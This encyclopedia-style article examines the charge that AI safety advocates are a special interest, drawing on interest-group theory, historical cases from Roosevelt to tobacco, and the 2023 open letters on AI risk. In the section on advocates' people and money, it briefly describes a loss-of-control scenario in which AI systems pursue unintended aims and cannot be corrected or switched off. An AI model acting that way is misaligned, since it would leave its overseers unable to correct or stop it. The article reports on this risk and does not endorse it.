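# Public labelling of AI safety advocates as special interests

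## What a special interest is, and who AI safety advocates are

AI safety advocates are the nonprofits, researchers and campaigners who press for measures against severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Their critics often call them a special interest, meaning a group that seeks benefits for itself at the expense of the general public. The alleged benefit may be money, jobs, political power or protection for a favoured company, depending on the critic. In October 2025, for example, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that the AI company Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

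Regulatory capture is regulation that comes to serve the firms it governs. Suppose a law requires every developer of large AI models to pay for an outside audit, and the audit costs about the same whatever the developer's size. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford it. A start-up may give up, leaving the large company with one fewer rival. The effect is the same whether the large company lobbied for the law to get rid of competitors or because it was worried about AI, so the effect alone cannot prove the motive. Sacks alleged the motive too when he used the word "strategy". A charity has no market share to protect, so anyone who extends this charge to charities has to show that the charities work on a company's behalf or name some other gain.

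These terms can also be neutral. Political scientists call almost any organisation that tries to influence government an interest group, and the public-health article *Ultra-processed products industry operating as an interest group* uses "special interest group" for any such group once it becomes politically active to protect itself or promote its interests. In everyday politics, "special interest" is an accusation, and hardly anyone applies it to their own side.

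### Special interests and the public interest

James Madison wrote about factions. In Federalist No. 10, one of the essays of 1787–88 defending the proposed US constitution, he defined a faction as a number of citizens "united and actuated by some common impulse of passion, or of interest", as reprinted in LibreTexts' *Interest Groups*. The impulse also had to run against the rights of other citizens or the lasting interests of the whole community. Because that impulse can be passion alone, a movement of believers with nothing to gain can be a faction. A majority can also be one. Madison thought abolishing factions would mean abolishing liberty, so he hoped instead that they would check one another in a large republic.

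Madison's definition of a faction depends on the community having lasting interests that someone can identify. This makes it awkward to use in a policy dispute. To call AI safety advocates a faction in his sense, a critic would first have to show that their proposals harm the community, which would already win the argument about the proposals.

Twentieth-century pluralists dropped the assumption that a society has an interest all its members share. Arthur Bentley, in *The Process of Government* (1908), treated politics as groups pressing on one another, and thought that a full description of the groups would leave nothing out. David Truman, in *The Governmental Process* (1951), argued that political science need not account for an interest that includes everybody, because no such interest exists; even in wartime, a country has pacifists. On this view, claiming to speak for the public interest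 is another tactic in the competition between groups.

If Bentley and Truman were right, the term "special interest" does not distinguish an AI safety charity from the investors who oppose it. Mayer (2008), in *What Is This "Lobbying" That We Are So Worried About?*, cites the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who uses the term so broadly that it includes political parties and governments.

According to Mayer, most scholars now hold a milder position, that the public interest is whatever a proper decision-making procedure produces, but they disagree about which procedure is proper. Some want officials kept at a distance from interest groups, which would supply data and analysis, perhaps only on request. Others want officials to hear from everyone affected by a decision. Mayer sides with them, partly because citizens learn about government and take part in it through interest groups. He worries about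 groups that give officials and the public distorted facts, or that do officials personal favours. Advocates of any cause can choose whether to act this way.

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider argued that the pluralists had discarded a necessary distinction between public and special interests. He defined the public interest as the interests that all, or substantially all, members of a community share. His example, as Mayer notes, was national survival. Because the definition requires only "substantially all" members, a few dissenters, such as Truman's pacifists, do not stop an interest from being common. Many AI safety advocates say that survival is at stake, but people who all want to survive can still disagree about whether a given bill makes survival more likely.

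Jeffrey Berry made the distinction applicable to particular organisations in *Lobbying for the People* (1977), which draws on a survey of 83 national organisations with offices in Washington and on his own work inside two of them. He defines a public interest group as one that seeks a collective good whose achievement would not selectively and materially benefit the group's own members or activists. A collective good is one that people enjoy whether or not they helped to get it, such as clean air. A benefit is selective if it goes to the members but not to others, and the satisfaction of seeing one's cause win does not count as a material benefit. The definition does not require the group to be moderate, popular or correct.

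A trade association of chip makers that lobbies for a subsidy clearly fails the test, because its members receive the money and taxpayers provide it. This is true even if the country needs more chips.

A league against capital punishment passes the test. Schattschneider had used this example, comparing the National Association of Manufacturers with the American League to Abolish Capital Punishment, whose members, he observed, did not expect to be hanged. If the league wins, the people who gain materially are prisoners facing execution, and hardly any of them are members. A league for keeping the death penalty would also pass, so passing the test is little evidence that a group is right.

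A charity whose staff depend on the cause for their salaries is harder to classify. Imagine thirty people who campaign for cleaner air and would be out of work if donors lost interest. Their salaries are material and selective benefits, but they come from the campaign itself. Berry's definition of a public interest group concerns the benefits that would follow from the campaign's success, which might well put the thirty out of a job. The charity therefore strictly meets the definition. It would not if the law it wants would itself pay the staff, for instance by making companies buy inspections that the charity sells. In either case, the staff have a financial reason to keep finding that the air is dirty.

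How much that reason matters in practice is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from the environmental movement. Zywicki (2002), in *Baptists?*, argued that environmental groups that really served the public would rely on the best available science, be willing to compromise with other social and economic aims, and consider cheaper alternatives to traditional regulation. He concluded that the groups did badly on all three counts and behaved like any other interest group. (His title alludes to "bootleggers and Baptists", Bruce Yandle's name for a coalition of profiteers and moral campaigners who support the same rule.)

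The inference is shaky because a group that sincerely overestimates a danger would also resist compromise and distrust cheap alternatives. These tests therefore cannot show whether a group is motivated by greed or zeal. Zywicki also counts activists' personal desire for more environmental protection among the things they want government to subsidise. Berry would not call that a material benefit, and counting it as self-interest would make every political conviction self-interested.

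Lowry (1997), in *The Private Production of Public Goods*, used financial data from 16 environmental groups to test competing ideas about what their managers want. He found that the groups' other activities subsidise their production of public goods. Managers who cared only about income would have little reason to allow this. However, the sample is small and covers only one field, and a manager can believe in the cause and still want the organisation to grow.

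Berry's test can be hard to apply even when a group's accounts are public. Biskowski, in the encyclopedia article *Public Interest Group*, points out that wilderness set aside in Maine belongs in principle to the whole country but is most useful to people in New England. He also notes that safety, environmental protection and economic growth are all public interests, yet they conflict when a nuclear power plant is proposed. AI regulation looks similar, since someone who wants faster medical research and someone who wants fewer catastrophic accidents can both be seeking collective goods.

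Groups also have good reason to present themselves as serving the public interest. In another encyclopedia article, *Public Interest Advocacy*, Heaney recalls that the pharmaceutical industry set up Citizens for Better Medicare in the late 1990s to fight prescription drug legislation. He argues that classifying a group means looking beyond its stated mission to its sources of money and political support. So it is fair to ask both AI safety groups and their opponents who funds them.

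The classification matters because a group that people come to see as a special interest loses a reputation for disinterestedness that would help it in politics. Businesses usually have more money than other groups, but Mayer found that the money often buys only a weak advantage, possibly because non-business groups can more credibly claim to work for the public good.

### Interest, conflict, insincerity and error

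People who use the label tend to treat several charges as one, though each needs different evidence. They might apply it, for example, to a researcher at a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities who tells a legislature that such tests should be compulsory.

She has an interest in the matter, since the law would probably bring her employer more work. Anyone can find this out by looking up where she works, and much the same is true of nearly everyone who testifies.

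She also has a conflict of interest, which is a stake that could bias someone's judgement, whether or not it has done so. Her interest is a conflict because the legislators are relying on her judgement of how well the tests work. The mother of an asthmatic child has a strong interest in clean air, but no conflict of interest when she asks for it, because nobody takes her for a neutral expert. Disclosing a conflict lets the listener allow for it but does not remove it.

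A conflict of interest does not imply that she is insincere. To show insincerity, a critic would need something like private messages in which she calls the tests useless, or a pattern of conduct that makes no sense if she believes what she says. Conflicts of interest probably do much of their damage among honest people, who read what their colleagues read and find it convincing.

Finally, she may be wrong. The only way to tell is to check whether the tests find dangerous abilities that developers miss, and whether anyone acts on the results. Her salary and her sincerity have no bearing on how well the tests work.

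The same applies to a venture capitalist who tells the same legislature that compulsory tests would kill start-ups. His portfolio gives him an interest, and a conflict of interest if the legislators treat him as an expert on the industry. They can't tell from it whether he believes his forecast, much less whether the forecast is true. On either side, the usual trick is to prove the interest, which is easy, and let the audience assume insincerity and error, which are hard to prove.

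### The people and the money

AI safety advocates warn of roughly two kinds of risk. One is misuse, such as people using AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems become more capable than humans and pursue aims nobody intended, and nobody can correct the systems or switch them off. Some advocates think loss of control could end in human extinction. Others think the odds are low but the stakes still justify precautions. Advocates propose measures ranging from testing and incident reporting to an international halt to development.

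For most of its history the movement worked out of public view. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an "inside game" in which advocates took jobs at the leading AI companies, in government and at think tanks. (Transformer covers AI policy, and its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has itself received money from AI safety funders.) The organisations differ a good deal in what they do and in what they could gain:

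- Research nonprofits, such as Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, study how to keep advanced systems under control, or whether anyone can.
- Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. METR, a nonprofit, says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to models. The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work as part of the government.
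- Think tanks, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, write policy proposals and train people who go on to work in government.
- Campaign groups, such as PauseAI and Stop AI, address the public and hold protests. PauseAI forbids its members any illegal activity.

Safety-minded companies are a separate case. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, warns of many of the same dangers as the nonprofits, but it also sells AI models and so has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI. The nonprofits don't acquire that interest by agreeing with Anthropic about the dangers.

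AI safety advocates often disagree with each other. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that some people in AI safety wrongly see certain companies as "good guys". In his view, all the leading developers are in the same dangerous race. The writer Anton Leicht has argued against building a popular movement because he fears it would confuse the policy debate and tie serious organisations to protesters the public sees as cranks. A critic who speaks of "the AI safety lobby" therefore has to say which of these people they mean.

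Much of the money comes from a few very rich donors, many connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. The movement also supplied much of the early funding and staff for AI safety work. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical AI safety research and said it expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another major donor. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns and makes grants, received a very large gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network.

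American advocacy groups commonly rely on patrons. Nonprofit Quarterly's *In Whose Interest* describes a generation of these groups set up largely with money from foundations and wealthy donors, and reports the complaint that such money produces professional organisations whose members are well educated and upper-middle-class. That complaint is about whose priorities get heard, not about profit, and it fits AI safety rather well. A critic who wanted to allege a profit motive would have a better starting point in Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, which Tallinn led and Moskovitz joined.

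## How the label was used before AI

American reformers once used "special interests" mainly to mean big business. Former president Theodore Roosevelt used it that way in a speech at Osawatomie, Kansas, on 31 August 1910, which the White House's *From the Archives* (2011) reprints. He said that special interests "twist the methods of free government into machinery for defeating the popular will". He said these interests had been cotton and slavery before the Civil War and were now corporations, and he wanted closer control of the railways and of the "combinations", or trusts, that dominated the trade in meat, oil and coal.

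Roosevelt said corporations spent money on politics and got favourable laws in return. An investigator with access to their books could check that claim, and Roosevelt's remedies followed from it. He wanted to ban corporate political spending, make campaigns account for their money before elections as well as after, and have an expert commission recommend tariffs. He thought small interests were no purer than big ones, and on tariffs he called them "equally selfish" but less successful. He also insisted that every special interest was entitled to justice, but not to a vote in Congress. His opponents made the same accusation against him. He complained that one Kansas newspaper habitually called him the tool of Wall Street.

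### From railways to trade unions

By 1984 politicians of both parties were using the phrase "special interest" against trade unions. In October 1983 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, endorsed Walter Mondale, a former vice-president, for the Democratic presidential nomination. It had never before backed a candidate before the parties had chosen their nominees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AFL-CIO Feels the Heat From Key Democrats*. The National Education Association, a teachers' union, also endorsed him. His rivals John Glenn and then Gary Hart called organised labour a special interest and attacked Mondale for accepting its support. Ronald Reagan's campaign repeated the attack in the autumn of 1984, according to Multinational Monitor.

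Mondale's union endorsements were undisputed, but it was unclear whether he would side with the unions when their interests conflicted with the public's. Time's *Mondale's solid union support is a double-edged sword* reports that journalists pressed him for a week to name one major domestic issue of recent years on which he had disagreed with organised labour. He first avoided the question, then said repeatedly that he would not spend his time offending his supporters, which served him less well than naming a disagreement would have.

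Mondale also tried to turn the charge around. At a Democratic dinner in Iowa, where four opponents had just chastised him for pandering, he said he was proud to stand with teachers. He then attacked an economic measure that he said had cost millions of Americans their jobs. *Mondale Shifts Strategy, Returns Fire on 'Special-Interest' Charge* reports that he called it the clearest clash between special interests and the public interest that he could recall.

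Mondale won the nomination and lost 49 states to Reagan. "We paid the penalty of being labeled a special-interest group," Douglas Fraser, the retired president of the United Auto Workers, told Time's *Election '84*. Other union leaders blamed Mondale for not campaigning directly on labour issues. Nobody can say how much the label hurt him, because the economy was growing fast and Reagan was popular.

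The label did fit the unions in one respect. Jeffrey Berry's definition of a public interest group excludes a union that wins higher wages for its members, but it also excludes an employers' association that wins lower wages.

### The "new class"

A decade before Mondale's campaign, conservatives had found a way to apply the special-interest label to people who seemed to have nothing to gain. Their main target was Ralph Nader, who made his name in 1965 with *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book about dangerous cars, and later founded groups that sued, lobbied and investigated on behalf of consumers. They also had in mind the environmental movement and Common Cause, which John Gardner founded in 1970 to campaign for cleaner government. Nader had been making much the same charge as Roosevelt. The New York Review of Books quotes him describing government as a "bustling bazaar of accounts receivable"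 for industry.

Irving Kristol, who edited the journal *The Public Interest*, gave the counter-charge its best-known form. He made it partly in the Wall Street Journal, which published "The Environmentalist Crusade" on 16 December 1974 and "Business and 'The New Class'" in May 1975, according to the online archive Contemporary Thinkers. Kristol defined the new class as "some millions of people whom liberal capitalism has sent to college" to help manage a rich and highly technical society. *Intellectuals on Tap*, a hostile reply in Dissent, lists the class's members as educators, journalists, city planners, social workers, editors and civil servants.

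The argument begins with the expansion of universities after the Second World War, which produced a large group of people who made their living from their knowledge and owned little capital. Peter Steinfels, in a passage from *The Neoconservatives* (1979) that the U.S. Intellectual History Blog reproduces, traced the group's supposed power to its expertise and its posts in large organisations that depend on expertise. They gain influence whenever a decision moves from the market to an agency or a court, because agencies and courts need lawyers, economists and scientists. A federal rule on car brakes or factory smoke moves a decision this way, so educated activists who demand the rule in the name of the public are also advancing their own class, whether or not they realise it.

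Kristol wrote that they were "not much interested in money" but "keenly interested in power", meaning the power to shape society. William Rusher of National Review made a cruder, economic version of the argument in 1975. Chronicles (1990) quotes him urging America's "producers" to limit the growth of "this rapacious new non-producing class".

Some of this was accurate. In 1977 President Carter gave a consumer activist power over the car industry when he put Joan Claybrook, who had run Nader's lobbying group Congress Watch, in charge of the federal car safety agency. But someone who sincerely wanted safer cars would also have wanted that job, so her taking it is weak evidence about her motive.

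Two causes these groups supported are hard to reconcile with the theory that they were a class seeking power through regulation, since such a class should favour moving decisions to government almost everywhere. Nader supported airline deregulation, which Congress passed in 1978, leading to the closure of the board that had controlled fares. Common Cause promoted "sunset" laws, under which agencies expire unless legislators renew them, and Colorado passed the first of these in 1976.

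It is also doubtful that the class existed. Many corporate lawyers, engineers and bank economists had the same degrees as Nader's staff and similar institutional positions, but opposed what he wanted. *Chronicles* objects that the term labels a set of attitudes as a class. Daniel Bell, the sociologist who had founded *The Public Interest* with Kristol, called the new class "a muddled concept". He agreed that American society was changing, with the state becoming more independent and the culture more hedonistic, but denied that the new class had caused the change.

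*Dissent* pointed out that Kristol himself was an editor, a columnist and a professor. The Nation's *The Impresario* reports that an investment banker financed his journal from 1965 and that the Olin, Bradley and Smith Richardson foundations supported it. The New Republic's *Two Cheers for Capitalism*, a review of his collected essays, notes that he wanted corporations to use their philanthropy to shape public opinion. An argument that discredited Nader because of his backers and ambitions would also discredit Kristol.

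*The New Class of Neoconservatism and the De/legitimization of American Capitalism* (Battistini, 2023) treats the new class as a category central to the rise of neoconservatism. The category let critics attribute a selfish motive to anyone who campaigned for regulation, even someone with no money at stake, and financial records could not disprove it. The Breakthrough Institute's *Raiding Progress* blames Nader and his allies for undermining American liberalism. This criticism concerns the movement's results rather than its motives, so it could be true even if all of them were selfless.

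### The "Billionaire's Club"

On 30 July 2014 the Republican minority on the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2014) issued *The Chain of Environmental Command*, a 92-page staff report on who pays for environmental campaigning. The committee had issued a report on a similar subject in 2004 and updated it in 2008. The staff of David Vitter of Louisiana, the committee's senior Republican, wrote the 2014 report, which relied much more on documents than Kristol had.

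The staff alleged that a "Billionaire's Club" directed the environmental movement through private foundations to restrict fossil fuels. According to the committee Republicans' summary, the activist groups only pretended to be independent and citizen-funded, and some of the local ones were "faux grassroots". Former activists who had joined the Environmental Protection Agency, the federal pollution regulator, allegedly steered public grants to their old employers. The staff also suggested that charities were indirectly funding political activity, which US tax law restricts.

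Much of the evidence was about how large the donations were and how they were routed. The Washington Free Beacon's *The 'Billionaire's Club' Behind the Green Movement* reported that the staff counted more than $250 million in fundraising by 15 organisations, including $58 million for the Nature Conservancy and $53 million for the Environmental Defense Fund. One foundation, Sea Change, got more than 40 per cent of its 2010 and 2011 funding from a single Bermuda company that seemed to exist only on paper. Sea Change supplied 15 per cent of the Energy Foundation's contributions in 2011, yet the Energy Foundation did not list it as a partner. These are fair grounds for asking where the money came from, though the staff admitted they did not know why the donors stayed anonymous.

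The allegation of a front group is weaker. The example was Bold Nebraska, which opposed the Keystone XL oil pipeline. The Washington Times (2014) wrote that the group had received millions from out of state, but the payments it listed total $155,000: $140,000 from the Tides Foundation in California between 2010 and 2013, and $15,000 from a San Francisco fund that Tides also supported. That is a significant sum for a small organisation, but it does not show that the donors created the group, or that Nebraskans' objections to a pipeline across their land were insincere.

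The staff found that the EPA had given more than $27 million in public grants to major environmental groups under President Obama. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Environmental Defense Fund had each received more than $1 million, small sums compared with their private donations. Former colleagues of the recipients held senior posts at the agency, which created a conflict of interest that needed managing. Showing favouritism would have required evidence that better applicants had lost or that officials had ignored the rules. The staff did cite objections from state regulators in the case of one group, the Louisiana Bucket Brigade.

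According to the summary, the billionaires stood to advance a "personal political agenda" and gain tax deductions. But a donor in the top federal tax bracket of 2014 who gave away $100 in cash saved about $40 in tax, and so ended up about $60 poorer. The California Policy Center's *The Dead Billionaire's Club That Runs the Environmental Movement* agreed that a few foundations had taken control of the movement, but pointed out that most of the billionaires had died. Those donors could no longer profit from solar panels, though their foundations still had agendas.

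The accused replied mostly by attacking the accusers. Jane Kleeb, Bold Nebraska's director, asked for a matching investigation of the oil companies' campaign donations and front groups. DeSmog, a website that tracks opposition to climate policy, reported that oil and gas was Vitter's main source of campaign money and that he owned utility stock. Greenpeace noted that he had opposed laws to make donors public. These replies were relevant to whether Vitter cared about transparency, but they didn't explain the Bermuda company. The EPA's spokeswoman did respond on substance, saying that only the agency's leadership made its policies and that its plan for power stations drew on what states and utilities were already doing.

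Vitter's staff had picked an under-studied subject. Nisbet (2018) observes that the big grantmakers in this field are also major funders of academics and nonprofit journalism, which gives many scholars and reporters reason to be cautious in judging them. He cites an earlier finding that researchers had mainly studied conservative donors who blocked climate policy. The House Oversight Committee announced that Vitter and Representative Darrell Issa were also investigating whether the Natural Resources Defense Council had improperly influenced the power-station plan. At a U.S. Senate hearing in the Congress that began in January 2025, a speaker alleged that entities tied to the Chinese Communist Party were also funding American climate groups.

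### Climate scientists and their grants

The scientists whose work these groups relied on faced a separate accusation, that they exaggerated global warming to win research money. Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at MIT, made a more careful version of it in the Wall Street Journal on 12 April 2006. He asked who puts money into science "where there is nothing really alarming". He pointed out that federal spending on climate research had grown from a few hundred million dollars before 1990 to $1.7 billion, and he complained that scientists who dissented lost their grants. Rick Perry, then governor of Texas and a presidential candidate, went further in New Hampshire in August 2011, saying that a substantial number of scientists had "manipulated data so that they will have dollars rolling into their projects".

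Lindzen described a real incentive. Grants pay for students and equipment, and an American professor can often draw a month or two of summer salary from them. A field that the public considers urgent will get more grants. But governments would also spend more on climate research if the danger were real, so the rising budget fits both explanations. Perry alleged fraud, and to support that he needed at least one fraudulent dataset.

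Many critics thought they had found evidence of faked warming in November 2009, when someone released thousands of emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. In one, a scientist wrote of using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures estimated from certain tree rings, which stop tracking thermometer readings after about 1960. In July 2010 an inquiry led by Muir Russell, a retired civil servant, concluded that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt. It also called the resulting graph misleading, because the caption did not explain what its makers had done, and criticised the unit for a consistent lack of openness.

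A better test of the grant theory than reading scientists' emails is to see what scientists find when their money comes from somewhere else. Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist who had doubted the existing temperature records, built a new one with funding from donors that included a foundation of Charles Koch, whose fortune comes partly from oil. In 2011 his team reported essentially the same warming as the existing records showed. Exxon's own scientists had projected the warming much earlier. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared the company's internal projections from 1977 to 2003 with later temperatures and found most of them accurate.

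Another test is whether old forecasts predicted too much warming, as they should have if researchers inflated them for money. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 and found no systematic tendency to predict too much warming or too little. Ten matched what happened, and 14 did once the team corrected for how much greenhouse gas people actually emitted and for other outside influences on the climate. The study doesn't show that every press release or claim about hurricanes was accurate, but it is strong evidence against the idea that grant money biased the central result.

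### The tobacco companies

Readers who suspect that a public statement serves its authors' interests are sometimes right. On 4 January 1954, after recent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the main American cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They announced a research committee with an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry", and declared that they put people's health above every other consideration in their business.

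The companies openly paid for the committee, which they later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, but they lied about its purpose. Some of its grants supported ordinary science, but industry lawyers chose a set of "special projects" for their value in lawsuits and lobbying. A 1969 internal document from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson summed up the strategy as "Doubt is our product."

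Later the industry hid its sponsorship as well. In January 1993 the EPA published its finding that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer. The following month Ellen Merlo, a Philip Morris executive, wrote in an internal memo that "our overriding objective is to discredit the EPA report." That year the public relations firm APCO set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition for the company. The coalition presented itself as a group of scientists and others worried about bad science in general, and took up several subjects besides smoking. Another firm, Burson-Marsteller, used Philip Morris money to organise the National Smokers Alliance, which looked like a movement of ordinary smokers. Both groups are examples of astroturfing, which means presenting a sponsored campaign as a spontaneous citizens' movement.

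The public knows this because lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of pages of their files. In August 2006, after a trial of about nine months, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had violated federal racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades about smoking. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009. She based her findings on what executives and lawyers had written to each other, including evidence that they knew of dangers they denied in public.

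A reader without access to those files could still have learned something from the funding. In a 1998 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of second-hand smoke. Of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94 per cent concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 13 per cent of the other reviews. Whether the companies had bought opinions or found scientists who already held them, a reader in 1998 had good reason to discount a reassuring review once she knew the industry had paid its author.

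## The open letters of 2023 and the charge that warnings serve AI companies

In 2023 the heads of several AI companies told the public that their products might one day cause human extinction, and critics suspected a commercial motive. Most of the argument was about two open letters, though the heads of the leading companies signed only the second.

### The two letters

The first letter was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. Companies could keep using and improving their existing systems. The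 institute also wanted lasting measures, including new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI and public funding for technical AI safety research. Some of the researchers who signed could have applied for that funding.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign open letter*), and the total later passed 31,000. Early signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. No executive of a major AI developer supported the letter (Los Angeles Times, 2023, *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology*).

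Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering, pointed out in spinellis.gr's *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a pause at GPT-4's level would have given OpenAI's rivals time to catch up, and that many signatories worked for companies that would gain. Elon Musk fits the description best. He helped to found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018, and incorporated his own AI company, xAI, on 9 March 2023, shortly before the letter came out. His foundation also gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, though Vitalik Buterin's gift of cryptocurrency that year was worth far more.

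Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called the idea that Musk was trying to slow down the competition "quite hilarious" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and said Musk had no role in drafting the letter. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) names institute staff as the writers, with advice from Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. So Musk had an interest in the pause, but there is no sign that he shaped the request, and most of the other signatories had no company competing with OpenAI.

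The second letter, the *Statement on AI Risk*, came from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, on 30 May. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

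This time industry leaders signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mostaque, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI, two senior Microsoft executives and two co-founders of xAI. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed. Many other signatories had no AI company to promote, among them Russell, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, who had left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers.

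The executives who controlled the most advanced models had not asked anyone to stop training them. The one-sentence statement they signed proposed no rules, so it could not shut out competitors. However, two weeks earlier, on 16 May, Altman had told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, and start-ups worry about this kind of barrier. On 22 May, he and two colleagues wrote that smaller projects, including open-source ones, should be exempt from licences and audits if they stayed below a high capability threshold.

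### The distraction charge

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March the four published a critical reply through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru had founded. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but objected to its talk of "powerful digital minds". They argued that such language exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility away from the companies that build them. Those companies, they said, were exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and model designs.

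These criticisms do not depend on anyone being insincere, but some critics also said who benefited. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI". She was by then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which distributes openly shared models and so had its own stake in how governments regulated them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the letter would help the companies it was supposed to restrain.

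Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was useful marketing for someone in Altman's position, because customers and investors would assume that a product that might end civilisation must be very powerful. After the May statement, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called the Center for AI Safety's funding opaque and wondered whether its campaign was connected to executives' calls for regulation. The centre did not immediately answer the newspaper's question about its donors. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had publicly listed a grant of about $5 million to the centre in 2022, so a good part of its funding did not come from an AI company.

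In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, with delegates from 28 countries and guests including Musk and Altman. Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the summit reflected "a complete industry capture of this conversation". She argued that if companies set the tone, any regulation that followed would further entrench them. Her worry about access was reasonable, given who attended. But capture usually means a rule that serves the companies, and the summit's declaration contained no binding rules. The declaration also covered bias, privacy and fairness, subjects that the safety agenda had supposedly displaced.

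In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by the German watchdog AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) later gave a fuller account of the alleged strategy. He contrasts AI executives with the tobacco companies, which responded to unwelcome findings by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives drew attention to hypothetical catastrophes while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, a law aimed largely at documented problems such as discrimination. In his account, this made present risks look small and let the companies present themselves as the only people able to control their creations. He points out that American and European policy papers from 2016 and 2021 did not mention societal collapse. In September 2023, however, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the May statement in a speech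 that also praised the companies' voluntary commitments in the United States.

The change in official language was real, but Kayser-Bril's evidence that the companies planned it is thin. He attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, although a nonprofit wrote it and hundreds of others signed it. He thinks a secret agreement is unlikely and suggests that executives noticed how well the story worked. He also writes that none of the executives who called for the moratorium kept to it. Starting xAI in 2023 was an odd thing for a supporter of the pause to do, but the pause applied only to models stronger than GPT-4. xAI's first model came out that November, after the proposed six months had ended, and scored below GPT-4 in the company's own tests.

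It is also uncertain whether talk of extinction pushed other harms aside. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, thinks it did, and that "safety" may become a veneer for companies whose systems discriminate or underpay people. He compares the 2021 draft of the AI Act, where "safety" mostly meant the safety of people, with a parliamentary press release of December 2023 that promised "safe" AI. But the same sentence of the press release promised respect for fundamental rights, and the Act passed in 2024 kept its rules on uses such as hiring.

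Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim on the public in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, participants shown headlines about AI catastrophes became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The result may not apply to legislators, who have limited time, or to funders, who have fixed budgets.

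The institute denied that the two concerns were rivals, and said it had supported the AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, likewise urged governments to address misinformation and malicious use alongside the risk of extinction. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) surveyed the dispute and found that both camps distrust the companies and support many of the same policies. The camps disagree most about how likely AI systems are to escape human control. People who put that chance near zero will see attention to it as a waste, and may look for someone who profits from it.

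### Bootleggers and Baptists

Investors feared that the warnings would lead to too much regulation. Marc Andreessen made their case with a theory that the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983 while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle started from a puzzle he met while reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s. Many of the regulations seemed to him absurdly expensive for what they achieved, and he expected to teach the regulators some economics and to find companies eager for relief. But many regulators knew economics quite well, and some companies were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of the rules.

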